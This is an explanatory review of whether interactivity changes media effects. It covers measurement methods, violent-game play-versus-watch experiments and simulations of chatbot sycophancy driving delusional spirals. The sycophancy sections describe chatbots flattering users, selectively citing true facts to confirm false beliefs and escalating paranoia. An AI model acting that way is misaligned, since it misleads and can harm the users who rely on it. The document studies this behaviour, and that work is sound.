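# Does interactivity change the psychological effects of generated content compared with static media?

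## What interactivity is and how a media effect is measured

Media psychology is the study of how films, games, news and other content change what people feel, believe and do. Much of its evidence concerns static media, which stay the same whatever the viewer or reader does. In a video game, what appears on the screen depends on the player. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text) are more responsive still, because they compose each reply for the person who has just typed a message. It is hard to establish whether this responsiveness makes psychological effects larger, smaller or different in kind, partly because a responsive medium usually also differs from a static one in several other ways.

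### One message in three forms

Suppose a woman who wakes at four every morning comes across the claim that bad sleep does lasting damage to memory. She might read it in a magazine article, or in a letter from someone who knows about her early waking and builds the case around it. Or she might spend fifteen minutes with a chatbot that makes the same case and answers her objections. If the chat leaves her more worried than the article would have, at least four things could be responsible.

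A chat may contain more content than the static version it is compared with. The amount of content a person receives, called the dose, can be measured in minutes, words or claims, and these measures do not always change in proportion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When they told the chatbot to be brief, the average conversation shrank by 52%, from 1,226 words to 588, but the number of factual claims in it fell by only 32%. A chat and an article of equal length can therefore contain different numbers of claims.

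Tailoring means fitting a message to one person, which a writer can do without any back-and-forth. The letter is tailored, unlike the article. A reply is contingent if its content depends on what the user said. If the woman objects that her grandmother slept five hours a night and stayed sharp until ninety, the chatbot can address that example. The letter was written in advance, so it cannot respond to her objection even if its author knew her well.

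The user's own activity might also change how they feel before any reply arrives, since typing out a worry means recalling it and finding words for it. Costello and colleagues considered this possibility for beliefs, because explaining a belief can expose gaps in it. All their participants wrote down their theory and their evidence for it, including those who then received one tailored message instead of a dialogue. Comparing these participants with those who had a dialogue therefore holds part of the user's activity constant.

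Most comparisons change several factors at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a 200-word text with political conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations persuaded people more, but they also involved a larger dose, contingent replies and more activity from participants.

### Degrees of interactivity

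Interactivity is the degree to which what a medium presents next depends on what the user has just done or said. The idea goes back to a stricter definition by the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli, who proposed in 1988 that an exchange is interactive to the extent that a third or later message takes account of how the earlier messages related to one another. Suppose a user mentions waking early, gets some advice about it and then asks about naps. In Rafaeli's scheme, the answer is fully interactive if it takes account of the early waking and the advice already given, and merely reactive if it responds only to the word "naps".

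Quiring and Schweiger (2008), in *Interactivity*, quote this definition and object that it is too narrow. An emailed question and its answer would not count as interactive, because there is no third message. They prefer to treat interactivity as a matter of degree that increases as more exchanges depend on one another. The graded definition is more useful for comparing media, since few of the media people use are wholly responsive.

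Adding buttons and menus does not necessarily raise interactivity in this sense. In *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, Sundar, Bellur and colleagues distinguish a "functional view", which counts such features, from a "contingency view", which is based on whether the system's output depends on the user's inputs, including earlier ones. They also distinguish contingency from the user's impression of it. In their experiment, 110 people each used one of five versions of a film search site. Showing users their own search history strengthened their impression that the site was responding to them, but a live chat function did not do so appreciably.

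A film is at the bottom of the interactivity scale because the viewer can pause it or walk out but can't change the next scene. In a game, the player's steering and shooting change the next second of play, and earlier choices may change later levels, though only within what the designers built. Virtual reality is a way of displaying content, so it has no single place on the scale. *The effect of Virtual Reality on evoked potentials following painful electrical stimuli* describes two versions of the same virtual boat trip. In the passive version people could only look around, and in the active one they shot balls at 120 targets along the river.

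A scripted chatbot matches the user's message against rules and picks a prepared reply, so the user influences which reply appears but not its wording. A generative chatbot writes each reply using the conversation so far, and can meet even Rafaeli's strict test turn after turn. This does not clearly make it "more interactive" than a game, because a game responds many times a second to a few kinds of input, while a chatbot responds less often but to anything the user can put into words. Quiring and Schweiger list speed and range of options as separate characteristics, which a single scale would combine.

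### Measuring an effect

An experiment on the sleep claim could randomly assign 2,400 people to three groups of 800. One group would read the article, another would have the conversation, and the control group would chat with the same system about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their worry about their memory from 0 to 100. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss their sleep with a chatbot may already be more anxious than people who pick up a magazine. A survey of the two audiences would confuse that difference with the effect of the medium.

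The effect of each version is its group's average minus the control group's average. Without the control group, changes that would have happened anyway would look like an effect. Costello and colleagues had their control participants chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 1.4 points out of 100. People who enter a study because they score high on something tend to score a little lower the second time, whatever happens in between.

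Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study, and a conversation takes more effort than reading a text. In the same experiment, 5.1% of the dialogue group dropped out, against 0.8% of those who got a single message. If people left because the chatbot irritated them, the results from those who stayed would overstate its effect. The effects remained large in a reanalysis that counted every dropout as unchanged.

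To compare effects across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is the standardised difference, d:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

If worry scores have a standard deviation of 20, an article that raises worry by 4 points has a d of 4/20, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Bodily measures can also be expressed as d. In *Effects of game interactivity on perceived emotional challenge, mixed-affect emotional experiences*, heart rate averaged 78.1 beats a minute among people who played a game and 74.2 among people who watched, a d of 0.43.

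The choice of standard deviation can change an effect size considerably. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the standard treatment lowered belief by 10.9 points. The standard deviation of the scores was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. The researchers divided 10.9 by the average of the two and got an effect size of 0.54. Dividing by the earlier standard deviation alone would have given 0.70.

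Studies without random assignment usually report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two variables move together on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size, r is roughly d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1. Converting r to d does not strengthen the evidence about cause. If heavy chatbot users are lonelier, chatbots may have made them lonelier, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use.

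Most experiments measure people within minutes, when an effect is likely to be largest. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The effect of a hundred such conversations can't be predicted from these results, because the effects could add up or weaken with repetition.

### Yoked controls

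A yoked control is a comparison group that sees exactly what an active participant produced but has no influence on it. Cole, Yoo and Knutson (2012) used one in *Interactivity and Reward-Related Neural Activation during a Serious Videogame*. They randomly assigned 57 undergraduates either to play *Re-Mission*, a game made for young cancer patients, inside a brain scanner, or to watch and hear the stream that one of the players had generated. Each watcher got the same explosions as the paired player, in the same order and for the same number of seconds. When play began, reward-related brain regions responded more strongly in the players. Vivid pictures cannot explain this difference, because both groups received the same dose of the same pictures and sounds.

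The design isolates participation as a whole, because players also move their fingers, plan, and believe that they are in control. *Visually evoked responses are enhanced when engaging in a video game* describes a way to separate out the effect of that belief. In addition to playing and watching, participants had a "sham play" condition, in which they watched a recording and were falsely told that their brain activity controlled it. A difference between sham play and watching would come from the belief in control, since participants have no actual control in either condition.

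Some similar controls match the groups less closely. In the trial protocol *A mechanism-oriented immersive virtual reality intervention for psychological distress and helplessness-related processes*, the passive group has the same headset, scenery and session length as the active group, but the interactive features are switched off. Passive participants sit on a virtual bench and do not see what any active participant saw, so the groups differ in content as well as in control over it.

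Conversations are harder to yoke than games. If a man reads the transcript of the sleepless woman's chat, he receives the same words, but the replies deal with her early waking and her grandmother, so they are neither tailored to him nor contingent on what he writes. Pairing people with similar problems would help somewhat. Adding another group, whose members each get a letter tailored to them and as long as the chat, would probably work better.

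### The live-to-static ratio

One way to express the result is the live-to-static ratio, which is the effect of the interactive version divided by the effect of the static version, each measured against the same control group. A ratio of 1 means interactivity adds nothing, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the effect. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare it across outcomes such as worry scores and hours of lost sleep.

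It also fails badly when the static effect is small. The table shows two invented outcomes of the sleep experiment, with 800 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20. The 95% intervals are ranges built to contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

| | Article has a clear effect | Article has almost no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average worry, control group | 40.0 | 40.0 |
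| Average worry, article | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| Average worry, conversation | 46.0 | 42.5 |
| Static effect | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Live effect | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Live minus static (95% interval) | 2.0 (0.04 to 3.96) | 2.0 (0.04 to 3.96) |
| Live-to-static ratio (95% interval) | 1.5 (1.01 to 2.62) | 5.0 (anything above 1.03 or below −0.65) |

In both columns, the conversation raises worry by two points more than the article does, with the same uncertainty. The ratio of the two effects is 1.5 in the left-hand column and 5 in the right-hand column, where its interval has no upper limit. A headline that chatbots are "five times as harmful as articles" would depend on the article's half-point effect, which is indistinguishable from zero in this experiment.

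Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why better statistical methods cannot make a ratio reliable when the confidence interval around its denominator includes zero. The denominator could be arbitrarily close to zero, which would make the ratio arbitrarily large. Methods that always return a finite interval can greatly overstate confidence. Reporting only the ratios with finite intervals does not help, and can make the stated confidence level meaningless. Averaging does not necessarily help either. In the extreme case where both effects are pure noise around zero, the mean of many such ratios is no more informative than any one of them.

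The problem arises with real data too. In the scanner study by Cole and colleagues, the response of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, averaged 0.234 in players and 0.060 in watchers when play began. The difference is fairly solid (p = 0.01). The ratio, about four, is very uncertain because the watchers' average is not clearly above zero, given a standard deviation of 0.19 and about 28 watchers. The difference between the live and static effects therefore has to be reported alongside the ratio or instead of it.

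### Larger, or different in kind

Testing whether an interactive medium has a larger effect than a static one requires comparing them on the same outcome, against the same control group and, ideally, at the same dose. Testing whether the effect is of a different kind requires other evidence. The article and the chat might leave the woman equally worried, yet after the chat she might return every night to ask for reassurance. An article offers little to return to, so its effect on that behaviour would be close to zero. The ratio of the two effects would then be uninformative for the behaviour that differed in kind, because it would involve dividing by a number near zero, and an experiment that measured only worry would find no difference.

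*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which chatbots changed people's attitudes and got them to sign real petitions. Across the versions tested, the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on signing.

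## Theories and simulations of how a responding system changes its user

Psychologists developed their main theories of media influence for film and television and later applied them to games. The theories give several reasons to expect a responsive medium to affect people more than a static one, though there are plausible reasons to expect the opposite. Simulated conversations with chatbots address the narrower question of what happens to a person's belief when the chatbot's replies depend on what the person already believes.

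### Reasons to expect larger effects

According to psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people learn behaviour both from direct experience and from watching others. A boy can learn from watching a film hero end an argument with a punch. If he plays the hero in a game, he also decides to throw the punch and sees what follows, which is closer to direct experience. The theory gives no figure for how much playing should add to watching.

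Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, give a more specific account based on scripts, which are mental outlines of how a situation unfolds and what people do in it. Each rehearsal strengthens the links within a script and connects it to other ideas, so it comes to mind more easily. Their example is a child who has watched people on television settle several thousand disputes with a gun. Someone playing a shooting game may rehearse that script more often in an hour than a viewer does, and always from the shooter's position.

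Anderson and Bushman combined these ideas in the general aggression model, which describes one cycle of a social encounter at a time. Features of the person, such as a hostile disposition, and of the situation, such as an insult, change the person's thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. The person then appraises the situation and decides how to act. With repetition, the knowledge that guides these steps becomes automatic. Interactivity is not a separate factor in the model, so a game should have a larger effect than a film only if it provides more rehearsal, stronger feelings or more arousal. Ferguson and Dyck (2012) argued in *Paradigm Change in Aggression Research* that the field should retire the model.

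Players also earn rewards for their own acts, whereas viewers only see a character rewarded. The players Cole and colleagues scanned had stronger reward responses, which fits this idea but does not prove that they learned more. Because players decide what the character does, they may also identify with it more closely than viewers do. Presence, the sense of being inside the place on the screen, could also make events there feel more like things that happened to the player. Carnagey (2007) considers games a qualitatively different medium from film and television, mainly because they are more interactive and immersive.

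Self-persuasion is probably more important for chatbots than for games. People who argue a case in their own words tend to choose the arguments they find most plausible. When the sleepless woman types out a list of three times she forgot a name, she gathers her own evidence for the claim about her memory.

In an interview on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's site, Anderson said there were theoretical reasons to expect larger effects from violent games than from television and film. He thought the tests in his own book supported this, but said researchers had not studied the question adequately and had no definitive answer. The comparison is complicated because games can be frustrating. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cites studies in which the apparent effects of violent content vanished once researchers matched violent and non-violent games on difficulty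 or competitiveness. A game could therefore leave people more aggressive than a film because they kept losing, even if they learned no more from its violence than from the film's.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Interaction takes effort and attention. A player who is counting ammunition and watching for the next attacker may hardly notice the suffering on the screen, while a film viewer has nothing to do but watch. The effort can also reduce exposure to the content because people stop early, as some did in the conspiracy dialogues.

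Users of interactive media also have some control over the content. The woman can tell a chatbot that the subject is upsetting her and ask about something else, whereas an article about memory loss stays the same. The same control would let her ask for reassurance every night, so it protects only people who use it to get away from what disturbs them.

She can also object, for instance by bringing up her grandmother, and people who voice a counterargument may hold on to it. A chatbot built to persuade can rebut the example. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy, might drop the claim about her memory and praise her reasoning. If she voices her fear instead, the same chatbot might confirm it. Responsiveness could therefore push her belief in either direction, depending on how the system replies.

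### A model of a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

A delusional spiral is growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation, as when an accountant came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Many people blame sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates an ideal Bayesian user to examine how sycophancy could cause these spirals. Such a user revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, given what she assumes about her source.

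Their model fits the sleepless woman if her memory is in fact fine. Let H = 0 stand for the false claim that early waking is damaging it, and H = 1 for the truth. She starts at 50% confidence in each. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, S. The model draws it at random from her current belief, so if she is 70% confident of the damage, she voices that fear in 70% of rounds.
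2. The bot privately samples some facts that bear on the question. In the simulations there were two, and each pointed either towards damage (D = 0) or away from it (D = 1). Facts favour the truth only weakly: p(D = 1 | H = 1) = 3/5 and p(D = 1 | H = 0) = 2/5.
3. The bot picks a reply, ρ, which is a claim about one of the facts. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and truthfully reports a fact chosen at random. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, true or not. In symbols, it picks the ρ that maximises p(H = S | ρ).
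4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, p(H | ρ) ∝ p(ρ | H) × p(H), and the next round begins.

The parameter π is thus the share of sycophantic replies. If she becomes certain, it is a by-product of many separate replies that agree with her, because the bot has no position of its own and no goal of convincing her of anything.

In the basic version she assumes that the bot is impartial. A reply that points towards damage then has a likelihood of 3/5 if the damage is real and 2/5 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds of damage by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. A reply that points the other way divides them by 1.5. Her confidence depends only on n, the number of replies for the false claim minus the number against it:

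odds of the false claim = 1.5ⁿ

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so reaching it from 50% takes 12 net replies (ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11.3).

With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. Under the model, the probability that an unlucky run of true facts misleads the simulated user this badly is below 0.8%. The rate of spirals was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it rose with the share of sycophantic replies (π), reaching one half at π = 1. When every reply is sycophantic, the replies carry no information about the world, and the direction her beliefs take depends on the opinions she happens to voice early on.

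### Comparison with random errors

This kind of sycophantic bot also makes things up, so the falsehoods alone might cause the spirals. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that replaces the sycophantic replies with claims chosen at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Like a careless magazine, it is misleading but unresponsive. Both bots give the user the same number of claims, so the comparison holds the dose constant.

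The table shows the probability that the next reply supports the false claim, calculated from the model's settings, when π is 0.8 and the other fifth of replies are impartial.

| User's confidence in the false claim | Impartial bot | Randomly erring bot | Sycophantic bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| 90% | 40% | 48% | 80% |

The erring bot and the sycophantic bot mislead an undecided user equally. Once chance has moved her towards the false claim, she states it more often and the sycophantic bot supports it more often, while the erring bot's behaviour does not change. The sycophantic bot produced significantly more catastrophic spirals at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, the arithmetic gives about 23% for the erring bot, compared with the 50% for the sycophantic one. The size of this gap depends on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose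 arbitrarily, but its direction follows from the feedback loop, in which the user's state and the system's output affect each other.

In the simulation, sycophancy moves users towards whichever answer they already favour. A user who leans towards the truth hears less support for the false claim from the sycophantic bot than from the impartial one. At π = 1, about half the simulated users become nearly certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their average confidence in the false claim is 50%, as it was at the start. An experiment that compared only their average belief with that of an untreated control group would therefore find no effect.

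*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a form of circular reasoning in which a user treats a chatbot's examples as independent support for her hypothesis, although the chatbot generated them by assuming that the hypothesis was true. This can happen even if she has no preference for agreeable evidence. The paper also tests the idea in a rule-discovery experiment.

### True facts and warned users

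Chandra and colleagues next limited the bot to true facts, though it could still choose which to mention. This reduced the rate of catastrophic spirals, but the rate still rose with π, and the increase was significant from π = 0.1.

This is because, in the model, each fact has a 40% chance of pointing towards the claim even when the claim is false. If the bot has two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. At π = 0.8, the truthful bot's replies support the false claim more often than not only once the user's confidence in it passes about 76%. For the bot that can invent facts, the threshold is about 53%. Fewer users drift as far as 76% by chance, but those who do enter the same kind of loop.

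The simulated chatbot had only two facts to choose from. With five, the chance of finding a supportive one rises to 92%, and a chatbot that can search the internet has far more than five. Truthfulness therefore probably protects users less in practice than in these simulations, at least on questions where the evidence is mixed.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot might be sycophantic. The warned user doesn't know how often it is, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and revises her estimates of π and H together. She had far fewer catastrophic spirals than the unwarned user, but still significantly more than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined when π was 0.6 or higher, because constant agreement is easy to detect. Occasional flattery is more dangerous because she has good reason to keep trusting a source that is often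 honest.

Among warned users, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the one that invented facts, so combining the remedies worked less well than the warning alone. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. Developers would still have good reason to eliminate false statements, but they could not assume that a warning label would prevent the remaining spirals.

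Real people who notice sycophancy do not always respond as the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some participants became more sceptical, while others considered the sycophancy acceptable or even welcome.

### How much sycophancy it takes

Chandra and colleagues use 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π, based on a benchmark called SycEval. Enders (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, quotes a much lower figure from the same benchmark, 14.66%, for cases in which models gave up a correct answer to conform to a user's mistaken belief. This measure is narrower, and it comes from mathematics and medical questions, which have right answers. Neither number measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone who is worried about her memory. The rate also differs between models. In a test with simulated users reported in *LLM Spirals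 of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

Whether a low rate is harmless depends partly on how beliefs behave when nobody is reinforcing them. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assume that a belief tends to return to its resting state. If L is the logarithm of the odds of the false claim, and the user has no initial leaning, their equation is

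dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L

The term aL is the feedback. Its strength, a, is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much flattery moves the user. The other term pulls the user back towards indecision, with a strength set by r. Near L = 0, sinh L is almost equal to L, so if a is below 2r, the pull is stronger than the feedback and any small leaning dies out. Above that threshold, the leaning grows until the two terms balance. With a at twice the threshold and r = 0.5, the user settles at about 90% confidence in one answer or the other.

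Chandra and colleagues' model has no such pull, so every reply has a permanent effect. This is why even a little sycophancy raises the risk in their model, while Ghosh and colleagues' equation has a safe region. Human beliefs seem to fall somewhere between the two models. In the political persuasion experiments described earlier, less than half of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. A person may therefore have time to recover between monthly conversations with a chatbot, but not between nightly ones.

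### Loops within a chat, across chats and through training

The loop in these models runs within a conversation and takes seconds or minutes. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chatbot's replies change too. The title is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user becomes more confident and writes something more suspicious. Since a language model receives the whole conversation at every turn, its next reply tends to be more suspicious as well. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification, but they do not claim that a chatbot literally believes anything.

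To illustrate the idea, they simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Each ran for ten turns and began with the user wondering whether not being invited to lunch meant that colleagues were excluding them. A third copy rated the paranoia of every message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's paranoia also predicted the chatbot's (0.450). Both estimates controlled for each speaker's own earlier paranoia.

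This is weak evidence about people because the researchers told the simulated users how paranoid to be and gave the chatbot one of six personas, some of them designed to reinforce paranoia. The same model also wrote both sides of the conversation and graded them. The simulation does show that two streams of generated text can escalate together. In real chat logs, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found statistical signs that users and chatbots influenced each other, though the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The replies of Chandra and colleagues' bot do not depend on what it said before, so their model leaves this influence out.

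The feedback can also continue, more slowly, from one conversation to the next. Some chatbots store information about a user, so a later chat could begin by treating the woman's failing memory as an established fact. Without stored memory, the chatbot would start a new chat without the agreement built up in earlier ones, but she would still bring her own belief, which is enough for a spiral in the model of Chandra and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues recommend starting several independent conversations with slightly different leanings to see whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence. Stored memory would interfere with this check, because the conversations are independent only if nothing carries over between them.

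The slowest loop runs through training, in which developers collect human ratings of replies and adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people often prefer agreement, so training on their ratings can lead a model to validate beliefs whether or not they are accurate. The change reaches everyone who uses the next version, including people who never rated a reply. User preferences also shape the product through business decisions. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that users objected to the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, and that OpenAI then said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier".

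Static media also have a slow loop of this kind. A film studio looks at ticket sales before it commissions a sequel, and a magazine editor notices which covers sell. But they can't change the next scene or paragraph for one frightened viewer or reader. An experiment that compares a chat with a fixed text written by the same model can detect only what the exchange itself adds, not the effect of the training loop, because training has shaped both texts.

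Social media feeds fall between static media and chatbots. Enders describes the relationship between users and their feeds as largely unidirectional, unlike conversations with chatbots, but a feed that reacts to clicks selects posts according to the user's past behaviour. It works somewhat like the bot that can choose among facts but cannot invent them, except that the feed has a very large supply of posts to choose from and those posts may be false.

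### What simulated users leave out

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This holds only under the model's rules, because the simulated woman can't close the laptop, ask her sister whether she seems forgetful, or see a doctor. Ordinary people can do all of these things, even though they reason much less well. The simulated woman also counts every reply as fresh evidence. A real user who hears the same argument for the eighth time may get bored with it or find it more convincing because it is familiar, and we can't learn which from the simulation.

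*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* criticises models of this kind for relying on assumptions that are empirically false or not optimal. Chandra and colleagues report that their qualitative results do not depend strongly on the numbers they chose, but this does not rule out that people update their beliefs in some entirely different way.

The simulated user also begins undecided, whereas few people are undecided about whether they live in a false universe. Someone who gives that idea a 1% chance would voice it in about one round in a hundred, and a sycophantic bot would agree with her common-sense view in most of the others. The model therefore better explains how an undecided person comes to believe something false than how an outlandish idea gets started. Consistent with this, Chandra and colleagues found fewer catastrophic spirals when simulated users started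 out closer to the truth.

The model can be extended to include consulting other people. Suppose π is 0.8 and the woman also hears impartial facts from elsewhere, which she gives the same weight as the chatbot's replies. While she is undecided, one outside fact per reply moves her towards the truth, on average, much faster than the chatbot alone would. Once she is 99% confident of the false claim, cancelling the chatbot's influence takes nearly four outside facts per reply. A conversation with her sister in the first week could therefore do more good than the same conversation a month later.

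Even four facts from her sister may not be enough, because this calculation assumes that she still trusts her sister as much as the chatbot. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises the possibility that users come to trust a chatbot more than outside sources, or to regard mainstream knowledge as irrelevant compared with the private understanding they have built with it.

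## Experiments that compare playing a violent game with watching it

The oldest experiments on how much responsiveness matters to real people used violent video games. Most research on these games compares a violent game with a non-violent one. Everyone in those studies plays, so they test the effect of the content. A much smaller group of experiments compares people who play a game with people who watch it, and these bear directly on interactivity.

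### A playground experiment

In *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video Games*, Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken (2008) took Dutch children aged 10 to 13 out of class in groups of three and used numbered slips of paper to assign each child a role. One child played the fighting game Tekken 3 for 15 minutes. A second, the player's yoked control, sat behind a partition and watched that game live on a television, with instructions to follow the character the player had chosen. The third played Crash Bandicoot 2, a non-violent game, in a separate room.

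The whole class then had free play, which came straight after the game for some children and up to three hours later for others. At the end of the day, the children named classmates who had hit, fought, insulted, teased, threatened or gossiped about someone. The researchers counted only acts that the children considered deliberately hostile, not rough play. This measure is more realistic than most laboratory tests of aggression because it covers real behaviour seen by people who know the child well. About a third of the children had guessed what the study was about, and the proportion was similar across groups.

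Boys who had played Tekken were more aggressive than boys who had watched it (p = 0.01), but not significantly more aggressive than boys who had played Crash Bandicoot (p = 0.16). Among girls, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.92).

Polman and colleagues analyzed data from 56 children, but only 28 were boys: eight who played Tekken, ten who watched it and ten who played Crash Bandicoot. They published rank-based test results without the underlying counts, but one set of counts reproduces all four of their results for boys. On those counts, classmates named five of the eight Tekken players, none of the ten watchers and two of the ten Crash Bandicoot players for at least one hostile act. If they had named one fewer Tekken player and one watcher, the difference between playing and watching would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.12, exact test).

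A study with groups this small can detect only very large effects, as Polman and colleagues acknowledge, so the result for girls is weak evidence that playing has no effect on them.

### The missing fourth group

Polman and colleagues concluded that, for boys, playing a violent game should lead to more aggression than watching violence on television. But the boys who played Tekken differed from the watchers in more than their part in the violence. They had also spent 15 minutes concentrating, pressing buttons and sometimes losing, which could make a boy irritable whatever the game is about. Separating the two explanations requires a fourth group that watches the non-violent game. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

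extra effect of playing when the content is violent = (played violent − watched violent) − (played non-violent − watched non-violent)

If playing makes boys equally irritable whatever the game, the two brackets are equal and the result is zero. Polman and colleagues could calculate only the first bracket. They discuss this gap and say that a fourth group would have further reduced their statistical power. The boys who played Tekken reported more frustration than the boys who played Crash Bandicoot, but frustration did not explain the aggression in the researchers' analysis. With so few boys, that analysis could easily have missed a connection.

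In the reconstructed counts, 20% of the boys who played the non-violent game were named as aggressive, compared with about 63% of those who played Tekken and none of those who watched it. The live-to-static ratio would be about −2, which has no sensible interpretation. Sitting still in front of a television for a quarter of an hour may have calmed the watchers and accounted for part of the difference between them and the players.

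Another objection, raised by Lin (2011) in *The Moderating Role of Media Interactivity*, is that Crash Bandicoot may not count as non-violent, because its hero has to defeat an enemy to rescue his girlfriend. If it does contain violence, comparing the two games would understate the effect of violence. However, all 15 students who rated the games before the experiment gave Crash Bandicoot the lowest possible score for violence.

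### Earlier and later comparisons

Several earlier experiments had found no difference between playing and watching, but Lin reviews them and finds problems with most. In 1987, Silvern and Williamson had children aged four to six watch a Road Runner cartoon, play Space Invaders or watch Space Invaders, and the children were about equally aggressive after each. However, the cartoon and the game had little in common apart from being violent. Meyers (2002) compared a wrestling video game with televised wrestling and found that violent content made children more aggressive, but the medium made no difference. The broadcasts had cheering crowds and fireworks that the game lacked, which might have made the televised violence look more rewarding.

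Graybill and colleagues, also in 1987, reported the null result that is hardest to dismiss. Their study included all four groups, with 137 children either playing or observing a violent or non-violent game. It found no effect of playing, violence or the combination of the two. The researchers suspected that the presence of observers had led the players to concentrate on their scores. The games were also very crude by later standards, although Lin cites research in which better graphics and sound did not strengthen the link between violent games and aggression.

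Experiments with adults more often find that playing a violent game has a stronger effect than watching it. Tamborini (2004) cites one by Calvert and Tan, in which people who played a violent virtual reality game listed more aggressive thoughts afterwards than people who watched. In another experiment, people either played an online game or watched it, alone or with others. Those who played became more aggressive than those who watched.

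Lin's first experiment, published as *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), randomly assigned 102 male students to play part of the game X-Men Origins: Wolverine, watch a recording of someone playing it, or watch the matching scenes from the film. The players showed larger increases in hostile feelings, aggressive thoughts and bodily arousal than either group of watchers. Including both kinds of watching separates the effect of playing from differences between computer graphics and real actors. But all three groups saw violence, so this experiment, like the one in the Dutch classrooms, lacked a nonviolent comparison.

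Jalette did include non-violent material, using the film The Matrix and the game based on it. Violence increased hostility more among players than among viewers, as theories of scripts and rehearsal predict. However, as Lin points out, players could encounter more violent acts than the film clip contained, which might explain their extra hostility.

### All four groups with the same game

Lin designed a second experiment to deal with these problems. It used the crime game Grand Theft Auto IV and 169 male students who had all played it before. In the violent mission, the main character fights his way through a building to free his cousin from kidnappers. In the non-violent one, he takes a woman bowling and drives her home. Each man either played one of these missions or watched a recording of it, and the number of enemies was fixed. Afterwards, the men rated their hostile feelings from 1 to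 7. The averages below are adjusted for how hostile the men felt beforehand and how frustrating they found the experience, among other things.

| | Played | Watched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent mission | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| Bowling date | 1.97 | 1.73 | 0.24 |

Playing increased hostility by the same amount in both missions, so the violent content had the same effect on players as on watchers (p = 0.99 for the difference). This gives a live-to-static ratio of 1 when each violent version is measured against its own non-violent counterpart. The estimate is imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the true difference between the effects on players and watchers could be about a third of a point in either direction, which is more than the 0.24 points that playing added.

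The difference between players and watchers was the same size for the violent mission and the date. It was significant only for the violent mission (p < 0.05, compared with p = 0.052 for the date) because 109 men were assigned to that mission and only 60 to the date. Lin mistakenly infers a "conditional" effect of interactivity on violent content from this difference in significance.

Results on the other measures were mixed. Lin gave the men word fragments to complete in either an aggressive or a harmless way. For example, "fi_ _t" could become "fight" or "first". Players completed 19.2% of the fragments aggressively and watchers 19.6%, so the increase in aggressive thoughts from the first experiment did not reappear. Diastolic blood pressure fell by about 4 points in the watchers but only 1 point in the players, perhaps because playing kept the men from relaxing. Heart rate did not differ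 between the groups.

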